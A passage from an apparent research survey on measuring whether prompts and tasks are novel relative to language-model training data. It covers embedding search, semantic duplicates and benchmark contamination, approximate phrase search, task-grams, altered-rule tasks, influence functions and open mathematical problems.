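In general, a random 1 percent sample has only a 1 percent chance of including a text's single nearest neighbor. The nearest document in the sample is, on average, the 100th nearest in the full corpus. If the corpus contains m equally good matches, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

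$$1 - 0.99^m$$

which is about 10 percent for ten matches and 63 percent for 100. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 1 percent of the Olmo 3 pretraining data, so they probably missed most matches with only one copy. Sampling affects density scores less if the researcher adjusts k, because the ten nearest documents in a 1 percent sample cover roughly the same region as the 1,000 nearest in the full corpus.

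Fast search software can cause a similar error. To avoid comparing a prompt with billions of passages, it often groups the embeddings in advance and searches only the most promising groups. If the nearest neighbor is in a group it skipped, the measured distance will be too large. Incomplete searches and samples can therefore overstate a text's novelty but cannot understate it.

A good match can also be retrieved without being ranked first. For 75.9 percent of the problems in one programming benchmark, Spiesberger and colleagues found an equivalent problem among the 100 closest matches in each training dataset, but the closest match was an equivalent for only 28.4 percent. Davydov and colleagues retrieved 100 passages partly for this reason. The best passage after their second comparison was usually among the first 20 retrieved and rarely among the last ten. This suggests that retrieving more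 would not have helped much, although they could not have detected this way a good match that the embeddings had ranked far lower.

The length of the corpus passages matters because an embedding combines everything in a passage. A sentence that matches a prompt exactly may have little effect on the embedding of the 500 tokens around it. The sentence's position in the passage also matters. Davydov and colleagues took a sentence from each of 9,518 documents and moved the passage boundaries around it. The passage containing the sentence ranked about one place lower on average when the sentence was near the end. The competing passages all came from the same document, so the effect could be larger in a search of a whole corpus.

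### Agreement with human judgments of novelty

Davydov and colleagues compared their scores with one person's judgments. For 149 TruthfulQA questions that both versions of the larger SmolLM2 model answered correctly, the person chose the more novel or creative answer without knowing which version had produced each answer. The choice agreed with the score 83 percent of the time. This was a fairly easy test because the two versions had very different average scores.

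Embeddings did much worse on a harder test. In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) showed 12 people with engineering experience a series of design ideas, such as measuring cups for blind people, and asked which of two variants was more similar to each idea. Embeddings of the full text matched the majority's choice only 51 or 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. A method that first separated each idea into its purpose, mechanism and implementation matched it 87 percent of the time.

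The embeddings failed mainly on small differences. They matched the engineers' judgments 94 percent of the time when only the core mechanism distinguished the variants, but 5 percent or less when both variants kept the mechanism and one changed a lesser part. Because that is far below chance, something about the variants, which a language model wrote, probably skewed the embedding distances. Yang and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbor score to choose the ten ideas that differed most from an existing set. Engineers gave these ideas an average novelty rating of 2.12 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for ideas chosen by the structural method.

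In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared several distances with human judgments of 300 attempts by AI agents to solve machine-learning competitions. Each attempt consisted of a plan and working code. Three annotators rated how much each attempt differed from the agent's earlier ones, from 0 for a routine variation to 4 for a completely new approach. The table shows how well each automatic score reproduced the annotators' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

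| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Rating by GPT-5 | 0.732 |
| Distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.637 |
| Distance to the average of earlier embeddings | 0.589 |
| Average distance to all earlier attempts | 0.503 |
| Cost of adding the attempt to a similarity graph | −0.329 |

The nearest-neighbor distance agreed best among the embedding measures, though its margin of error overlaps with that of the next best. This may be because it identifies repeated attempts better than the average distance does. If an agent tries five very different things and then repeats the second, people will call the new attempt routine. Its nearest-neighbor distance will be close to zero, but its average distance will still be large because of the other attempts. The graph cost has a negative correlation because it rises with the number of similar earlier attempts, so a high cost indicates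 low novelty.

These results only indirectly support using the nearest neighbor to measure how novel a prompt is. Each attempt was compared with at most nine earlier attempts at the same problem, so there was no search error or sampling. In a web-scale corpus, the nearest of billions of passages may share only the prompt's topic.

GPT-5 agreed with people better than any distance measure did, but it had to read all the earlier attempts, which would be impossible with a pretraining corpus. When Bhushan and colleagues compared attempts with up to 3,747 human solutions per competition, they used embeddings to retrieve the solutions closest to each attempt and had GPT-5 judge its novelty against those. The same combination could work for prompts, as long as the embedding search retrieves the relevant passages.

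## Paraphrases and equivalent problems in training data

An input with no exact match in a corpus can still have a close precedent there. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function that turns a nested list into a flat one. Spiesberger and colleagues found a function with the same purpose in Olmo 3's mid-training data. The benchmark's solution loops through a stack of unfinished lists, whereas the function in the training data calls itself on each inner list. The names and comments also differ. A search for long shared phrases would find almost nothing, but a model that had learned from the training example would already have a method for the exercise.

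Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the problem. They call training on such items soft contamination.

### Reworded test questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that rewording can easily hide benchmark questions from filters that search for shared phrases. They had a language model paraphrase the questions and try again whenever a filter still detected the result. In one arithmetic problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day and she eats three for breakfast. In the paraphrase, the ducks produce 16 eggs each day and three go into her morning meal. The numbers and the answer are unchanged, but a filter that searches for shared 10-grams does not detect the copy.

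Training Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on the paraphrased test sets raised its score from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM8K. Even training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised its score on the English originals to 80.9 percent. This was an extreme case, because the training set covered the whole test and the models made 16 passes over the MMLU paraphrases. The experiment shows how large a score increase a phrase filter can miss, but it doesn't measure how often real training data contains such paraphrases.

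Yang, Chiang and colleagues used embeddings to retrieve the training items closest to each test question, then asked a strong language model whether any of them was a rewording of it. In samples from two pretraining datasets, RedPajama and StarCoder-Data, they found matches for 8 to 18 percent of HumanEval, a set of Python problems. They also found many rewordings in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by GPT-3.5. A model that writes training exercises can therefore reproduce test questions without anyone intending it.

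### A search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues used the same two steps on a larger scale. They embedded a random 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data, along with all the data used to post-train its instruction-following version. For each test problem, they kept the training items in the top 0.1 percent by cosine similarity. They then took either the 100 closest of these or a random 100 in each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each item duplicated the test problem, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs Flash flagged.

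Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. Duplicates were very rare among pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 and made up 60 to 85 percent of pairs above 0.8.

To check the first judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labeled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognized at least 96 percent of the pairs that posed the same problem. It did worse when the training item was a more general version of the test problem, missing 30.4 percent of these pairs for CodeForces and 16.5 percent for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates.

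The paper concludes that its prevalence figures are lower bounds, since the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly reported and the search did not cover most of the pretraining data. This is convincing for MBPP, where the closest match alone was a duplicate for about 90 percent of problems, but less certain for CodeForces. A problem counts as contaminated if any of up to 500 pairs passes, which gives up to 500 chances for a false positive. The pipeline confirmed 1,150 CodeForces pairs out of as many as 234,000, or about one in 200, so even a very low false positive rate could account for a sizable share of them. The second judge should have removed some of these errors, but the hand-labeled sample is too small to show how many remain.

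Spiesberger and colleagues also used the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR, a set of long stories that a program generates from a tree of facts. The training items closest to these mysteries, by contrast, had a similarity of only about 0.4, and a manual review found no duplicates or even similar problems in the post-training data or the pretraining sample. A generated mystery with its own suspects and clues may have no precedent, whereas a short exercise about lists has probably been written many times.

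### How broad the definition is

The share of test problems with a duplicate in the training data depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to sort confirmed pairs by how the training item was related to the test problem. The table gives the percentage of pairs in each category for all 1,150 CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs.

| Relationship to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
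|---|---|---|
| Nearly word-for-word restatement | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Same problem in another human or programming language | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| Complementary version of the problem | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| More general problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Different problem solved by the same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

Only about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs are restatements or paraphrases. Most are different problems that need the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any stretch of a string. The pipeline matched it with a standard exercise, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The exercise's solution also works for the MBPP problem, but only after a programmer thinks of replacing each zero with 1 and each one with −1, which could be most of the difficulty.

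A duplicate also doesn't need to contain a correct solution. The pipeline matched an MBPP exercise on the volume of a sphere with a C-style function that divides 4 by 3 as integers. In C, this gives 1 instead of 1.33, so the function returns the wrong volume. The pair still fits the definition because the judge was told to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

### What standard filters remove

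Spiesberger and colleagues ran the confirmed pairs through filters that developers have described in their model releases and through some common alternatives. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of several of these filters would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character string (GPT-4) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Full Olmo 3 procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
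| Full Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All filters combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The comparison slightly understates how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already removed some matches from the data before releasing it. The remaining pairs were partly ones that a phrase filter had missed. Even so, passing a filter that catches fewer than one MBPP duplicate in 100 is no evidence that a test problem is new to the model.

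Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic-grid benchmark, in the reinforcement-learning data. Ettinger and colleagues had concentrated their filtering on mid-training and the long-document stage, which may explain why they missed the copies. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during reinforcement learning, probably in part because it was training on test puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected the data.

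Developers have relied almost entirely on matching strings. Of nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check for similar meaning, and it did not name the method. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes two Nvidia models, explains how Nvidia compares its post-training prompts with benchmark questions using both n-grams and embeddings. If a prompt contains at least half of a question's n-grams, or the two have an embedding similarity of at least 0.75, Nvidia has Claude Opus 4.6 assess how serious the overlap is.

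This should catch many paraphrases, but perhaps not many equivalent problems. In the Olmo 3 search, the share of duplicates rose most steeply at similarities between 0.4 and 0.7, below Nvidia's cutoff. The two projects used different embedding models, so their similarity scores are only roughly comparable.

### Training on semantic duplicates

A precedent in the training data does not necessarily affect the model, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested for an effect. They split each benchmark into a "seen" and an "unseen" half, fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 on copies or variants of the seen half, and tested it on the original problems in both. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions used for training. The MuSR variants keep the reasoning needed to solve each mystery but change the story and the facts that cast suspicion on the innocent suspect. The ZebraLogic variants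 are paraphrased puzzles, and the MBPP variants are reworded questions with new Python solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies: seen | Exact copies: unseen | Variants: seen | Variants: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |

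On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves. The model had not trained on variants of the unseen mysteries, so it must have learned something that applies to MuSR mysteries in general. Part of the gain came from the quality of the worked solutions. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them, accuracy rose to about 82 percent instead of 86 or 87.

Results on the other benchmarks were weaker. The gain of 7.2 points on unseen MBPP problems is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and training on variants that were also shuffled and moved to new subjects lowered accuracy by more than eight points. The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret because about half of the "unseen" puzzles were already in the model's training data.

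Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the corpus items that were most similar to the test problems without being duplicates. MuSR accuracy barely changed, which they take as evidence that a shared topic is not enough to improve accuracy. But the corpus contained nothing very similar to MuSR. The MBPP result is better evidence for their view, since the corpus contained many items close to MBPP problems and accuracy on the unseen half rose by only 2.4 points.

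### Realistic doses and related benchmarks

Ordinary training includes far fewer duplicates than these models were trained on. To estimate a realistic number, Spiesberger and colleagues started from the finding that about 40 percent of the top 0.1 percent of matches for MBPP were duplicates, which works out to four duplicates of each test problem per 10,000 training examples. They built a set of 10,000 examples, replaced 500 of them with four variants of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and trained three base models on the resulting set for ten passes.

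Accuracy on the unseen mysteries was higher after training with the variants than without them: 62.4 versus 51.0 percent for Olmo 3, 68.9 versus 59.0 for Qwen3, and 74.7 versus 63.3 for Qwen3.5. The paper reports these differences as gains of 10 to 11 points at natural rates of contamination. For Olmo 3, the gap appeared only late in training, partly because the model trained without the variants got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

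The "natural" rate comes from elementary Python exercises, whereas MuSR's own rate in the searched data was zero. Four copies may be realistic for any one mystery, but with all the copies combined, murder mysteries made up one in 20 training examples. Gains on the unseen half presumably depend on that share, which could be much higher than the share of any such genre in a real post-training set.

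Spiesberger and colleagues describe the gains as shallow generalization because the improvement extended to other problems in the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. The related benchmarks were poor tests of broader generalization. For MuSR, they used TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28 percent, when guessing would give about 24. A model scoring this close to chance may not show an improvement in the underlying skill. For the logic grids, they used school science questions, which require different abilities.

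The best-matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, since both ask for short Python functions and the model could already solve about half of each. The gain transferred for this pair, with training on MBPP variants raising the HumanEval score from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. Training on exact copies lowered it to 49.2 percent. The evidence that training on variants raises scores on the same benchmark is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't raise scores on other benchmarks.

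The work above required an open corpus, but Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tried to detect soft contamination from a model's behavior alone. They had copies of a model delete parts of 100 test questions, reword them and add irrelevant material, then gave the combined results to the same model to answer. The model sometimes scored higher on these than on faithful versions of the questions. Song and colleagues attribute this to fragments triggering what the model had learned about the test. This is weak evidence of contamination, because several rewordings can also make a question clearer, and with 100 questions a difference of a few points can easily be due to chance.

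### Approximate phrase search

Approximate search falls between exact search and embeddings, because it keeps the order of the words but allows some of them to change. SoftMatcha 2, introduced earlier for its fast exact search, gives each word its own embedding to find similar words. To search for "olympics gold medalist", it lists words similar to "olympics", such as "olympic" and "paralympics", and discards any that are not in the corpus. It then extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", keeping only the pairs that occur in the corpus, and continues to the end of the phrase.

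Discarding candidates at every step keeps the search manageable. Yoneda and colleagues found that each added token multiplied the number of exact lookups by 2.3, compared with 5.2 without their methods for discarding candidates. On FineWeb-Edu, 95 percent of approximate searches finished within 0.28 seconds.

The similarity of two phrases depends mostly on their least similar pair of words. If cᵢ is the cosine similarity of the words in position i, the score is

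$$1 - \log_{\beta}\left(1 + \sum_i \left(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\right)\right), \qquad \beta = 10{,}000$$

For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the score is 0.62. The program can also skip or insert words, with only a small penalty for words that carry little information, such as "the".

A close match can still differ on the point a user cares about. Compared with "olympics gold medalist", the phrase "olympics silver medalist" scored 84.8 percent for similarity, although it names a different achievement. The phrase "olympic gold medallist", which differs only in spelling, scored 82.0 percent.

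Yoneda and colleagues tested the method on 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They flagged a question if at least 80 percent of its ten-token runs had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact search had flagged 338 questions, and approximate search added 36. They checked these 36 by hand and found that 18 had the same content with small changes in wording or punctuation, 11 had the same template with different numbers, and seven were false alarms.

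In one of the 18, a question about direct and alternating current matched a sentence on the web except for capital letters and the word "in". One of the 11 was a problem about two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. FineWeb-Edu has the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by its solution.

The 29 real additions increase the number of contaminated questions by about 9 percent, which is much smaller than the results for MBPP and CodeForces. The main reason for the difference is probably that SoftMatcha 2 finds only light edits. It works one word at a time, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", and it would probably miss both the paraphrase about Janet's ducks and the list-flattening function. The studies also used different benchmarks and corpora, and SoftMatcha 2 did not search any post-training data.

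Lightly edited copies are common in web text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) took sequences that occur several times in the Pile and looked for near-copies of them. Of the sequences with 32 exact copies, 10 percent had more than 32 additional near-copies. The real numbers are higher because the search covered only sequences that were themselves duplicated. Counting exact copies can therefore greatly understate how often a model has processed nearly the same passage.

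### Renamed code

Programmers often copy code and change the names in it, which leaves the logic intact but breaks up exact matches. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of tracing altered code to its source. They took fragments from 100,000 pieces of public code and replaced some of the recurring words with random strings. A search method scored 100 if it always ranked the true source first and 50 if it always ranked the true source second.

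| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | Embeddings, then Winnowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace, which looks for long exact matches, outperformed the other methods on the shortest fragments but did worse than all of them on the rest. A 7-token fragment contains only about two names, so renaming often leaves it unchanged. A 60-token fragment contains about 16, and each replaced name cuts a long match into shorter ones that many other files share. Winnowing, an older method for detecting plagiarism, compares pieces of five characters. A new name changes only the pieces that overlap it, so most pieces still match. The last method uses embeddings to find 100 candidates and Winnowing to rank them.

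The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the OLMoTrace test used renamed code while only about half of the fragments in the other tests went through the renaming step. Random strings are also unlike the names programmers choose. The explanation should still hold for real code, because any new name breaks an exact match. If a user pastes a public function with the variables renamed, a phrase search may find only short matches and count the code as largely new.

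### What benchmark items can show about user prompts

These results are a good reason not to assume that a prompt is new just because it has no exact match in the training data. They also suggest that short, self-contained coding questions usually have an equivalent there. For example, a user's question about how to flatten a list is almost the same problem as the MBPP exercise.

Duplicate rates measured on benchmarks do not provide a percentage for prompts in general. Benchmark problems have a clear statement and a checkable answer, and post-training datasets contain exercises of the same kind. Many prompts depend on a private document, an earlier message or the user's taste. It is also harder to define a duplicate for these prompts. Learning to write a limerick about one coworker may help a model write one about another, but there is no single correct answer that would show the first was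 enough to "solve" the second.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured repetition among users' prompts, though not against a pretraining corpus. It examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January, and counting prompts with an embedding similarity above 0.95 raised this only to 9 percent. That strict cutoff would miss many paraphrases and nearly all equivalent problems, so the share of prompts with a close precedent is probably higher. But Chatbot Arena attracts people who test models with well-known puzzles, which should make its prompts more repetitive than most.

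Individual users repeat themselves more. For *MeanCache* (2024), 20 regular ChatGPT users, including professors and graduate students, ran a program on their own computers to compare their past queries. On average, 31 percent of a user's queries were very similar to one of their earlier queries. The sample is small, and some of the similar queries may be repeated attempts at the same request.

Training on such prompts has an effect similar to the one on MuSR. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, trained on different proportions of Chatbot Arena data. On 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, the version trained without this data won 23.5 percent of comparisons against a Llama model, and the version trained with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. Their MMLU scores were nearly the same (66.5 and 65.9 percent). The improvement may come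 from learning what Arena users ask, how they ask it, or what kind of answer they prefer, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

Running the two-step search on 1,000 WildChat prompts would take about 500,000 judgments if researchers again checked 100 matches in each of five datasets. They would first have to decide what counts as an equivalent request when a prompt has no correct answer. They would then have to check the judge's decisions by hand on real prompts, because its error rates there may differ from those on programming problems.

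## Whether the task itself is new

Task novelty is hard to measure because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a single task, and the same request can be new under a narrow definition and familiar under a broad one.

*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) writes a task as a function that turns an input x into an output y under background conditions w:

$$f_w: X \to Y$$

In ordinary addition, x is a pair of numbers, f is adding them, and w includes the convention of writing numbers in base 10. Using different numbers changes only x, while writing them in base 7 changes w. Separating x, f and w makes it easier to describe how a request differs from the usual one, but it doesn't settle whether addition in base 7 is a separate task.

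The problem is worse for tasks that combine several operations. With 1,000 basic operations, such as sorting a list or finding a rhyme, there would be a trillion possible sequences of four. Even if only one in ten made sense, a 100-token example of each sensible sequence would take 10 trillion tokens, more than the whole Olmo 3 pretraining mix. Most four-step requests therefore have no exact precedent, even though each step appears many times.

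### Task-grams

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, searched a corpus for traces of a task using "task-grams", which pair phrases from the task's questions with phrases from its answers. The two phrases can be far apart in a document, so a task-gram, unlike an ordinary n-gram, can connect a sentence with its translation several paragraphs later.

To build the pairs, they took n-grams from the input and the reference answer of each example, and kept those whose embeddings were similar enough. They then counted how often each pair occurred in the same document and calculated

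$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)}$$

Here C(a) is the number of times the question phrase a occurs in the corpus, and C(a,b) is the number of times it shares a document with the answer phrase b. If "tallest mountain" occurred 10,000 times and shared a document with "Mount Everest" 2,000 times, the result would be 0.2. (These counts are invented.)

Finally, they compared these values with the probabilities that a language model assigned to the same answer phrases, measuring the correlation between the model's ranking of the pairs and the ranking from the corpus. They call a positive correlation distributional memorization. This is broader than the usual meaning of memorization, since the model need not reproduce any passage word for word.

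The main experiments compared four benchmarks with the Pile, using the Pythia models. The table gives the correlations for pairs made with 3-grams and the trend as the models get larger.

| Benchmark | Correlation with corpus counts | Trend in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | above 0.35 | rises |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | above 0.25 | falls |
| MMLU, reasoning questions | weaker than for knowledge questions | falls |
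| WMT (translation) | not significant | |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | not significant | |

Factual questions tracked the corpus most closely, though a correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the variation unexplained. In translation, the larger models did better from languages with more task-grams in the Pile, but the probabilities of individual phrases did not follow the task-gram counts. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that occur in no document. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill that carries over between languages.

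They draw a similar conclusion about arithmetic from weaker evidence. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems, so the result is little evidence of how a model solves such problems. Task-grams also suit facts better than calculations. A mountain's description and its name often occur on the same page, but there is no particular reason for the numbers in a word problem to occur near the answer. The lack of a correlation may therefore be due to the measure.

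Wang, Antoniades and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for two benchmarks, once with phrases that are common in the pretraining corpus and once with rare ones. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | TriviaQA, rare phrases | TriviaQA, common phrases | GSM8K, rare phrases | GSM8K, common phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-Instruct 7B | 10 | 29 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
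| Pythia 6.9B | 9 | 17 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| OLMo 7B | 29.8 | 36.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.2 | 28.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Pythia-Instruct 6.9B | 23.2 | 23.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Common phrasing helped on factual questions, sometimes by a lot. The paper also reports that rare phrasing helped with arithmetic, but the largest gain was 1.6 points, and the standard error of a difference that size is around one point with about 1,300 test questions. Each version was also a single instruction, so something other than its familiarity might have affected the results.

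*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) follows the Pythia models through training and correlates their probabilities on TriviaQA with predictions from infini-gram, which uses the longest matching run of tokens instead of task-grams. The correlation peaked partway through training and then leveled off or fell slightly, while accuracy kept rising. About 72 percent of the matching runs were four tokens or shorter, so the correlation mostly measures whether a model has learned the statistics of short phrases. Even on factual questions, then, the later gains in accuracy did not come from following those statistics more closely.

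Task-grams would be hard to use on live prompts. The method needs many examples of the same task with reference answers, and its correlation describes the whole set, so it can't score a single prompt. A researcher could use the chatbot replies in WildChat as reference answers, but the result would partly reflect how models write.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another approach is to change one rule of a familiar task. A model that has learned a general procedure should be able to adapt, but one that has learned only the usual version should become less accurate.

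*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 on altered versions of 11 tasks. One altered version, for example, rotated the directions in spatial problems. The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but they mostly did better than chance. The paper also used simpler questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually passed this check and still did worse on the altered task, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain its errors.

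Those models are now several generations old. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic in base 10 and base 7 to eight open models trained to reason at length before answering. Base 7 uses the digits 0 to 6, and a sum of seven carries one to the next column, so five plus six is written 14 (one seven and four ones). The prompt explained the carry rule, and 11, the base-10 answer, counted as wrong.

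Each model had 32 attempts at every problem, and the problems used numbers of one to ten digits. All eight models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models left an average of 40 percent of the problems unsolved, the highest share for any combination of base and operation. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's failure rate in base-7 multiplication rose from 6 percent for three-digit numbers to 74 percent for four-digit numbers.

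The perfect result in base-10 addition shows that the novelty of the numbers matters little when the procedure is very familiar. There are about 80 quintillion ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a corpus of several trillion tokens can contain almost none of them.

Models were also sometimes capable of an altered task that they failed on the first attempt. The smallest model solved only 8 percent of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt, but 98 percent within 32 attempts. There are hundreds of possible sums, so guessing would not produce this result. The model could evidently carry out the procedure, but not reliably. The same model never succeeded at base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

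Some of the failures may be due more to length than to unfamiliarity. Liu, Wang and colleagues stopped each attempt at 10,240 tokens. Attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens, compared with 2,702 for base-10 addition, so many of the longer calculations may have been cut off before they finished. All eight models also date from 2025, so their failure rates don't set a limit on what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

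The web contains some base-7 arithmetic, since textbooks and programming sites explain number bases. The experiment shows what happens when a task is rare, but the researchers did not search a corpus to measure how rare it is.

A model given an altered task may answer the familiar version instead. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested this with problems whose premises contradict known facts. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.8 percent on a balanced comparison set and 41.2 percent on the contradictory problems. A three-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent. The paper attributes the drop to models falling back on memorized facts instead of using the given premise.

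If that is right, these problems are difficult partly because they are so similar to familiar ones. A completely new task would have no usual version to interfere with it. The drop in a model's performance on altered tasks therefore isn't a good estimate of how the model would do on a task unlike anything in its training data.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Influence methods start from a model's answer and estimate which training documents made it more or less likely. The exact way to do this would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see how the probability of the answer changed. That would be far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so researchers approximate it:

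$$I(d) \approx -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(d)$$

Here f is the log-probability of the answer and L(d) is the model's loss on document d. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, which describes how a quantity changes as the model's parameters change. The matrix H adjusts for how sharply the total training loss curves around the current parameters. A score of 1 means the document raised the log-probability of the answer by about 1.

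In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring every pretraining document for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled five million passages (2.5 billion tokens). They ranked these passages for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple linear equations. The table shows what they found near the top of the rankings.

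| Finding | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 80% | 100% |

The influential documents for factual questions often contained the fact, while those for slope questions often contained the formula or a program that calculates slopes. The slope documents included a short JavaScript function for the equation of a line and a multiple-choice question about the formula. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, whereas different factual questions mostly had different influential documents.

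Ruis and colleagues found that the sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that ranked below the top 500. They also tried questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and these mostly did not share influential documents. Similar wording is therefore less likely to explain the pattern, though the way the models laid out their steps did account for some of it.

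The main alternative explanation is that the models retrieve their solutions from rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics, and the documents they did find were relevant, which supports their view. But their sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a tiny part of a modern pretraining corpus, and they left out the data used to fine-tune the models on instructions. They also chose problem types that the models solved at least 80 percent of the time, so retrieval could be more important for harder problems.

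These results suggest that someone looking for a precedent for a task should search for demonstrations of the procedure, not only for the answer. They also suggest that two requests could count as the same task for a model if the same documents influence its answers to both. Tasks would then be defined by what the model learned instead of by a researcher's categories. For example, two slope problems with different numbers would usually count as the same task, while a slope problem and an arithmetic problem would not.

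Using influence scores to show that a task is new would be harder. A ranking always has documents at the top, even if none is relevant. In one case, the most influential document for a reasoning question had nothing to do with it. Someone would have to judge whether the top documents demonstrated the procedure, and a sample of the pretraining documents could still have missed one that did.

### Problems no one had solved

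Using open mathematical problems avoids the need to search a secret corpus. If no one had solved a problem when a model's training data ended, the data could not have contained a solution. This works only if the problem is truly open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions already in the literature.

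More recent results are proofs of major conjectures. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 26, 2026) announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that extreme focusing of a wave lasts only a short time, so a wave observed at a typical moment is much less concentrated. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension.

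The general solution was therefore new, but much of the surrounding mathematics already existed. The 2019 proof was available to learn from, as was a 2025 proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which is closely related. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary partial differential equation. Adding an equation to control a difficult one is a familiar strategy.

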